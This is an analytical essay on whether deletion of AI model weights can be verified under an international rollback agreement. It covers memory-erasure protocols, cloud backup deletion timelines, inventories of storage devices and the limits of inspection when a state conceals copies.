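*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) formally defines secure erasure. A protocol achieves it if, at some point in every successful run, the device's memory holds the same value as a variable in the verifier's memory, and that value is as large as all the device's writable memory. For a 1 TB drive, the value must be 1 TB long.

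### Shorter answers and spot checks

The drive could return a short checksum instead of the whole terabyte. An ordinary hash would not work, because the drive could compute it as the data arrived and discard each part afterwards. Perito and Tsudik therefore use a checksum that requires a secret key, and take the key from the last bits of the random data. The drive cannot start the calculation until everything has arrived, so it has to store the data first.

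Another option is to ask for a few randomly chosen blocks. If the drive is missing a share *f* of the random data and the inspector checks *t* blocks, the chance of noticing is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*t*.

In Perito and Tsudik's example, 1% of the blocks are missing and the verifier checks 512. They give the chance of detection as 99.94%, but their formula gives about 99.4%. For the 1 TB drive, the same formula gives these numbers:

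| Old data still on the drive | Share of the drive | Blocks to check for a 99% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 250 GB, the smallest compressed version of the example model | 25% | 17 |
| 10 GB | 1% | 459 |
| 1 GB | 0.1% | 4,603 |
| One 83 MB fragment | 0.008% | about 55,000 |

Spot checks work well for model weights because a copy is useful only if most of it survives, and a copy that large is easy to detect. The inspector must set a time limit for each answer so that the drive doesn't have time to fetch or recompute a missing block.

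A link of 400 gigabits per second can send a terabyte in 20 seconds, but writing that data to a drive takes far longer. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes tests by the engineering company Amodo Design in which a 1 TB solid-state drive rated at 4,000 MB per second slowed down after about 12 GB. The drive averaged about 160 MB per second and took roughly 1 hour and 35 minutes to fill.

Even a perfect erasure proof covers only the storage that the computer can address, so old data may remain in a solid-state drive's spare flash memory. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, note that research on these protocols does not aim for erasure that would withstand a forensic laboratory, because removing malicious software doesn't require it. An inspector worried that a state laboratory could recover the data would still want the drive purged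 or destroyed.

### Later protocols

Researchers have since reduced how much data the verifier must send and the need for isolation. In several newer protocols, the verifier sends only a short seed, and the device calculates the filling data itself. Each value depends on earlier ones, so a device that discarded a value would need a long calculation to recover it.

In Amodo's version, the engineers allowed one millisecond for an answer, enough time for their processor to compute about 40,900 hashes. They arranged the data so that recovering a discarded value would take at least 65,536 hashes, too many to compute in time.

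Some of these protocols guarantee only partial erasure. Gil-Pons and colleagues note that one from 2014 provably erases only 1/32 of the memory, or about 31 GB of a 1 TB drive. Proofs of space, a related technique for showing that a computer has reserved storage, cannot readily replace erasure proofs. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) explains that proofs of space need more memory than the amount they prove, so a large part of the device might keep its old contents.

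Until 2019, every protocol for proving erasure assumed the device had no outside help. Newer ones measure how quickly the device's answers arrive, since a distant helper would take longer to reply. In one example with 8 KB of memory and 71 timed rounds, a device has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing without erasing 90% of its memory.

Most of the testing has been on very small devices. Gil-Pons and colleagues tried seven protocols on three microcontrollers with 138 to 440 KB of memory, and the slow ones took several seconds. A terabyte is more than two million times the memory of the largest of these devices.

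### From one drive to a whole data centre

The inspector now knows that one drive no longer contains the weights. The proof concerns only the capacity of the device tested, so an identical drive on the next shelf would not have changed the result. To cover a building, the inspector has to include every device in it that can store data.

These devices must also be tested at the same time, as samdorey explains, because otherwise data could move from a device that is still waiting to one that has finished. Perito and Tsudik describe a related problem with testing several devices together. If all of them received the same random data and the same key, a device that had stored nothing could intercept and repeat the answer of one that had stored the data. They propose giving each device its own key, but they leave the proof that this is secure to later work, and the method still assumes that the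 devices do not help each other.

The time needed to wipe an AI server depends mainly on its drives. Amodo estimates that wiping the working memory of one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take about 43 minutes, but that filling 15 TB of drives could take more than 24 hours. Some memory must stay untouched to run the wiping software, and Amodo aims to keep this below 1 GiB (about 1.07 GB). That is negligible compared with a terabyte, but it adds up over thousands of machines. Network switches also have memory, and samdorey lists wiping them as an open problem.

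Filling the 5,000 shared drives of 20 TB each, 100 PB in total, would take about 33 hours at the speed Amodo measured, even with all the drives working in parallel. Sending 100 PB of random data over a single 400-gigabit-per-second link would take 23 days, so the inspector would need many links or a protocol that generates the data on site.

Before an erasure proof could begin, the provider would have to move its other customers' data out of the building. Much of that data would be encrypted, so the inspector could not easily tell whether it included the weights, and would have to follow it to the next data centre and start again there. Erasure proofs are therefore unrealistic for a public cloud region. They make much more sense for a cluster that one developer uses only for AI, where everything on the drives can be erased.

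### Why data alone cannot prove absence

Two developers could delete the same model in the same way and produce identical logs, certificates, inventories and erasure proofs, even though one of them has another copy on a drive that no inspector has examined. Making that copy did not change the original, and the copy does not affect the data the inspector receives. Any test that accepts the evidence from the developer without the extra copy must therefore accept it from the other developer too.

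Model weights are ordinary files, so a server could make a perfect copy before returning a proof of deletion, and better cryptography would not prevent this. Data stored in quantum states is different, because nobody can copy a quantum state without already knowing it. *Proving Erasure* (2019) describes a protocol in which a server measures such data in a particular way, which destroys the information, and announces the result as proof of deletion.

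An inspector doesn't have to rely on data alone, because storage devices are physical objects and there is a finite number of them. If the inspector had a complete list of the devices that could hold the weights, and checked each one, they could tell the two developers apart, since the extra drive would be on the list. The inspector would then need to prove that the list is complete, instead of proving directly that no copy exists. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists the burden of proving negative claims among the general challenges of verifying AI agreements.

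No such list exists even for AI chips, which are expensive and come from very few factories. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as facilities get smaller, finding hidden ones becomes infeasible before other kinds of enforcement do. A copy of the weights can sit on a drive of a type anyone can buy, which is smaller than any of these facilities and uses no power on a shelf.

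An incomplete inventory is still worth having, but its value depends on how a leftover copy came about. Suppose the inspector initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a copy remains, then searches 90% of the places where it could be and finds nothing. If the copy would be there by accident, and is equally likely to be in any of those places, the chance falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%.

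If someone kept the copy on purpose and knew which places the inspector would search, they would put it in the other 10%, and the chance would still be 20%.

### A careless provider, a concealing developer, and a state that controls both

When the developer is honest but the provider is careless, the danger is accidental copies, and most of the evidence in this section works well. The developer wants the same result as the inspector and can supply a list of its accounts, partners and checkpoints. The inspector can use inventories, hash searches and audits to find copies that both companies have overlooked. Destroying the encryption keys as well makes an overlooked backup matter much less.

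If a developer conceals a copy, its own logs and lists lose most of their value, and an honest cloud provider can be the inspector's best source. The provider's records of transfers, replication and old accounts are outside the developer's control, so they may reveal a copy that the developer didn't disclose. They don't cover the developer's own hardware or storage with a provider that the inspector doesn't know about.

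The developer's staff may know more. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate checking what a party has declared from ruling out what it has not declared. For both, they propose whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work alongside technical monitoring. They say the effectiveness of whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. A secret training run needs a large team, but one or two people may be enough to keep a copy of a file, so whistleblowers are probably less likely to expose a hidden copy.

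Evidence can discourage concealment even when it cannot prove that nothing was concealed. Under a rule Cankaya takes from cryptography, a party that wants to avoid being caught is deterred if the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. Deterrence works better if detection is unambiguous. A hash mismatch might indicate cheating, a software fault or a single flipped bit, so Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance how to investigate one.

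Confirming deletion is hardest when a state controls both the developer and the provider. Cankaya assumes this worst case, in which a government and all its domestic companies act together. The provider's certificate, the developer's log and a local auditor's report are then not independent evidence, because the same government could have ordered all three. The inspector can rely only on hashes that a body abroad received during training, equipment that the inspector's own side built, drives its staff saw destroyed, and whatever its intelligence services can find out.

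Harack and colleagues think satellite images and intelligence can show the broad outline of another state's activities, such as its investment in computing and power, but that detailed knowledge of its computations requires its cooperation. The same is surely true of the contents of its drives. The state decides which buildings to open, so an inspector can confirm the deletion of only the copies it is shown. The inspector may learn more by monitoring the AI chips that could run the model than by searching for the file, since even the 250 GB version needs about four of them.

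## What slow deletion means for an agreement to remove trained models

An international cap on training compute could include rollback, which would require each state to have its developers remove their private models above the limit. Suppose such an agreement takes effect on day 0 and covers the one-terabyte model from the earlier examples. The developer can issue the delete commands that day, but other states may have to wait about six months before they can treat even the declared copies as gone.

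### A timetable from day 0 to day 180

The timetable below is hypothetical. It is based on the deadlines that cloud providers publish, not on any draft treaty, and it assumes that the developer wants to comply. Once the customer can no longer restore the file, the provider promises to remove every copy within 180 days. As in the earlier backup example, it keeps monthly backups for 120 days. An administrator can lift any retention locks on the files.

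On day 0, the developer takes four steps in this order:

1. It declares every copy it knows of, including checkpoints, fine-tuned versions, shared snapshots, partners' copies and anything stored offline. The inspector compares the files with hashes recorded during training.
2. It stops replication, scheduled snapshots and its own backups, and turns off soft delete and any recycle-bin rules.
3. It lifts the retention locks.
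4. It deletes each file by its exact version, shuts down the servers that run the model and wipes their caches. Its partners do the same.

After that, the developer can only wait for the provider's backups to expire. If the developer deleted the files before turning off soft delete, the wait could be up to 90 days longer.

To finish all four steps in a day, the developer would have to start on the declaration well before day 0. Just reading the 701 TB of finished weights and checkpoints in the main account to compute their hashes takes about 16 hours at 100 gigabits per second.

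| Day | Declared copies | What the inspector can confirm | Who could still restore the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer and its partners have deleted the files and shut down the servers | The commands named the right versions, and a listing of all versions is empty | The provider, from its live systems and backups |
| 30 | The provider's internal recovery period is over | The provider's storage systems have acknowledged the deletion | The provider, from remnants on its drives and from backups |
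| 60 | The file has left the live systems | The provider states that this has happened | The provider, from daily, weekly and monthly backups |
| 90 | The last daily backup expired on day 74 | The provider's records show that the daily backups are gone | The provider, from weekly backups until day 116 and monthly ones until day 168 |
| 180 | The last monthly backup expired on day 168 | The provider certifies that no backup contains the file | Nobody, except perhaps a laboratory with drives or tapes that still hold old data |

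The developer's account is empty on day 1, so everything the inspector learns after that comes from the provider. If the same government controls both companies, the provider's later confirmations are weak evidence. They also don't cover any copy that the developer did not declare.

Two measures would shorten the wait. If the provider left the file out of its backups from day 0, the last monthly backup containing it would be from day −12, and the final backup copy would expire on day 108 instead of day 168. Destroying the encryption key would be faster, because a key scheduled for destruction by the developer on day 0 is gone on day 30 under the common default wait of 30 days, provided that nobody has kept a copy.

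### When one copy takes longer

The slowest copy determines when the whole model is beyond recovery. Some variations on the timetable:

| Case | Last delete command | Earliest day on which the inspector can rule out restoring a declared copy |
|---|---|---|
| The developer and its partners delete everything on day 0 | Day 0 | Day 180 |
| The same, and the only key to every copy disappears after a 30-day wait | Day 0 | Day 30 |
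| One partner deletes its copy late | Day 20 | Day 200 |
| A compliance lock on one copy runs until day 120 | Day 120 | Day 300 |
| A court order from day 90 freezes the backups for 136 days | Day 0 | Day 226 |

In the compliance-lock case, the developer could delete 2,144 of the 2,145 copies in the earlier inventory on day 0 and still hold a working model for 120 days. The provider's 180-day deletion period for the last copy would begin only on day 120.

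The court order in the table lasts as long as OpenAI's general duty to preserve chat logs did. Day 226 is an optimistic estimate, because OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already preserved even after that duty ended. A court could likewise require a developer to keep a backup of the weights.

A long deadline for declaring copies would delay deletion, as a lock would. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty gives states 120 days to locate and register their larger clusters of AI chips. If a rollback agreement allowed the same time for listing copies of models and required deletion only afterwards, the last backups might not expire until day 300.

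An agreement could require each party to list the copies whose deletion is delayed and say when it expects to delete them. It could also entitle the inspector to a record of every time someone reads those copies, since neither a lock nor a preservation order prevents reading.

### A deletion date and a date of irreversibility

On day 150 of the basic timetable, the developer could truthfully say it had deleted the model five months earlier, but the provider could still restore it. Google needed about a week to recover 1.5 PB of deleted music, mostly from tapes in offsite storage, and recovering one terabyte should be easier. A government that changed its mind on day 150 might therefore have the model back before day 160.

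An agreement should state two dates. The deletion date is the day of the last delete command. The date of irreversibility is the first day on which neither the developer nor the provider can restore any declared copy. Each copy has its own pair of dates, and the latest of each applies to the model as a whole.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts broken or surplus AI chips as working chips until its technical body has certified their destruction. A rollback agreement could likewise count a model as existing until the date of irreversibility. Until then, the agreement could require the provider to report any attempt to restore the model and allow inspectors to monitor the chips that might run it.

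The gap between the dates also matters if a state wants to leave the agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that a state give four months' notice before withdrawing from a compute cap, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. Finke wants the parties to have time to stay ahead if a state outside the agreement starts building one.

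A four-month notice period is too short for a rollback agreement. A state that deleted its model and gave notice on day 0 could leave on about day 122, when the last monthly backup would still exist for another 46 days. It could then lawfully restore the model from that backup without retraining. A notice period of more than six months would prevent this under the basic timetable, and so would destroying the key early.

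Slow deletion might make some governments more willing to sign. A state may be reluctant to destroy its best model if it suspects that a rival is only pretending to do the same. If it discovers the deception within the first few months, it can still recover its own model. However, a government that simply regrets the agreement can also recover its model during that time.

### Barnett's case for preventing training

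Barnett would not rely on deletion at all. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. His argument concerns "catastrophically dangerous" models, which include those that could cause large-scale harm themselves, those that could substantially help to develop such models, and those that someone could modify to do either.

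Barnett argues that once other states know a catastrophically dangerous AI model exists, its owner may be unable to convince them that every copy is gone, even if it is. Even tamper-proof logs kept throughout training would not prove that no copies remain, because someone could extract the weights by measuring physical signals that the hardware gives off. Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates developing such a model as one of five that are almost impossible to reverse.

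Barnett's first recommendation is therefore to stop such models from being trained. If that fails, he wants governments to monitor inference, the running of finished models. They could look for prohibited work, such as designing biological weapons or doing AI research, or verify that chips run only approved models. Either approach would require monitoring even small clusters if they could run the dangerous model. He admits this may be prohibitively difficult.

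Rollback is meant to remove models that already exist when an agreement takes effect, so prevention comes too late for them. Barnett's advice for these models is mainly to monitor chips, which also has gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find facilities that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. The example model runs on 16 chips. A hidden cluster of that size would be about 600 times smaller than the smallest facility satellites can reliably find, so finding it would require other methods.

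Chips are still easier to control than files because only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and nobody can copy a chip over a network. Monitoring may miss 16 chips, but it is much more likely to find the 16,000 that a widely used model might need.

### What the draft treaty does with existing models

Barnett also co-wrote the draft treaty, which focuses on limiting new training. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that already exceeded their limit of 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. Because developers have published the weights of many of these models, they consider it infeasible to stop people from using them. They think it is feasible to stop people from changing them substantially, so they would ban further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. The treaty's main articles do not require anyone to delete old weights.

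Leaving old models in use lets businesses and the public keep the services they rely on, and inspectors do not have to prove that any file is gone. It also gives states a reason to join the agreement, since members could keep using their AI chips under supervision.

The choice depends on existing models being safe enough to keep. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, running the available models did not obviously seem enough to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. They also warned that if a model can cause catastrophic harm just by running, governments will have to control inference as well as training. Developers have since released much stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra. A government that thinks existing models can now cause such harm has a stronger reason to demand rollback than it had in 2025, but a developer also has more to gain by hiding a copy.

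### Stored weights in the other proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in eight proposals, including the draft treaty, into 34 kinds, none of which is deleting existing weights. This is partly because they compare ways of controlling hardware, so a rule about stored files might fall outside their scope, and partly because the proposals themselves concentrate on computation.

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, aim to verify uses of AI that involve thousands of chips running for several months. Their six layers of verification include security features in the chips, devices that monitor the chips from outside, and interviews with staff. A stored copy of a model's weights uses no AI chips, and a copy running on 16 chips would be far below the scale they aim to verify.

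In their report for the University of Oxford, Harack and colleagues prefer rules on which models developers may create over rules on how people use them. They also describe speculative hardware that could show an inspector which model a device has loaded. This would help inspectors detect a banned model in use, but not files in storage.

Another of their ideas comes closer to making deletion verifiable, although they propose it for weapons that contain AI. Both states would encrypt a new model and install it on a device in a facility that both had checked, so that each knew there were no other copies. If the inspecting state held one of the keys needed to run the model, it could later disable the model by destroying that key, without having to trust the other state's deletion records. But the states would have to set this up when the model was created, the hardware does not exist yet, and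 the model could not be updated.

Scher and Thiergart list knowledge unlearning as an alternative to deletion, in which a developer trains a model further to remove its abilities in a dangerous field. They say current techniques are insufficient and estimate that the method is one to five years away. Even if unlearning worked, the inspector would still have to confirm that the original weights were gone.

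Confining weights to a few secure sites is more promising for future models. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper, published in March 2026, says that monitoring every copy of a deployed model may be possible if developers can protect the weights from theft in a small number of data centres. This would make a later deletion easier to confirm only if the protection also stopped the developer from copying the weights out of those sites.

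### The case for partial assurance

Arms-control agreements have never depended on complete certainty. Harack and colleagues quote 1988 testimony by George Shultz, then US Secretary of State, on a missile treaty concluded the year before. Shultz said there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but he supported the treaty because he thought its checks were good enough.

How much verification is enough is partly a political decision. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Daley warns that opponents of an AI agreement could cite every imaginable way of cheating as proof that the whole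 agreement is unverifiable. They could easily cite the possibility of one hidden drive, because nobody can ever rule it out.

Confirmed deletion of the declared copies would still make it harder to violate the agreement on a large scale. In the earlier example, the model runs on 1,000 groups of chips at 20 sites. After deletion, a government with a hidden copy could run it on a few unmonitored chips, but returning it to general use would require thousands of chips and many people who might talk. Evidence of a violation would also be clearer, because under rollback any use after the deletion date is a violation. If states could keep their old models, an inspector who found one running would have to work out whether that use was allowed.

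Deletion also leaves fewer copies for a thief to steal or an employee to forget about. Wilf-Townsend reports that supporters of court-ordered model deletion value it for deterring misconduct and limiting continuing harm. Neither benefit requires proof that every copy is gone.

A search helps less against deliberate concealment. Suppose the 20% risk in the earlier search example consists of a 15% chance that the developer has forgotten a copy and a 5% chance that it has hidden one. When the same search finds nothing, the chance of a forgotten copy falls to about 1.7%, but the chance of a hidden one rises slightly, to 5.8%. The search has removed most of the total risk, but the remaining risk is mainly that of a hidden copy, which worries a rival state most.

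The search itself may also be hard to accept. Daley points out that giving inspectors enough access to reassure one state can expose the other's secrets, while limiting access leaves more doubt. A full declaration of copies would reveal a developer's partners, its data centres and perhaps a classified laboratory. Daley therefore wants verification methods that provide evidence of compliance without revealing other information. A hash search by the provider comes close to this.

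### The reply that one copy is enough

Barnett would answer the case for partial assurance by arguing that a model that took 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few. Having only one copy would not slow anyone down for long either. If each copy takes 80 seconds to send over a fast connection and every recipient passes it on, one file can become 1,024 in less than 15 minutes. The delay in returning to large-scale use therefore comes almost entirely from the shortage of chips, which deleting files does not worsen.

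The owner of a hidden copy could also improve it. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s can perform 10^22 FLOP of training in 7.3 days. At that rate, the chips would take 73 days to reach 10^23 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit for further training of an old model. The treaty would not require anyone to monitor a cluster of that size.

A compute cap also makes hiding a copy more attractive. The cap would keep rivals from soon training something better, so the hidden model could remain among the best in the world for years. A state that deleted its own model would then be worse off than one that secretly kept a copy, and it might not find out until the other state used that copy. Daley similarly argues that if inspectors detect an illegal training run only after someone has copied the finished model, they have "information, not a warning".

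The strength of this reply depends on what the model can do with little hardware. If it can help someone build a biological weapon while running on a few chips, one remaining copy is enough, and deleting the other 2,144 gives little protection. If the main danger is that thousands of copies running at once could automate AI research, a hidden file is much less useful without a large cluster. Confirmed deletion is then worth considerably more, provided that inspectors also monitor the chips. Otherwise, a state with one hidden copy and enough hardware could be running the model at full scale again within days.
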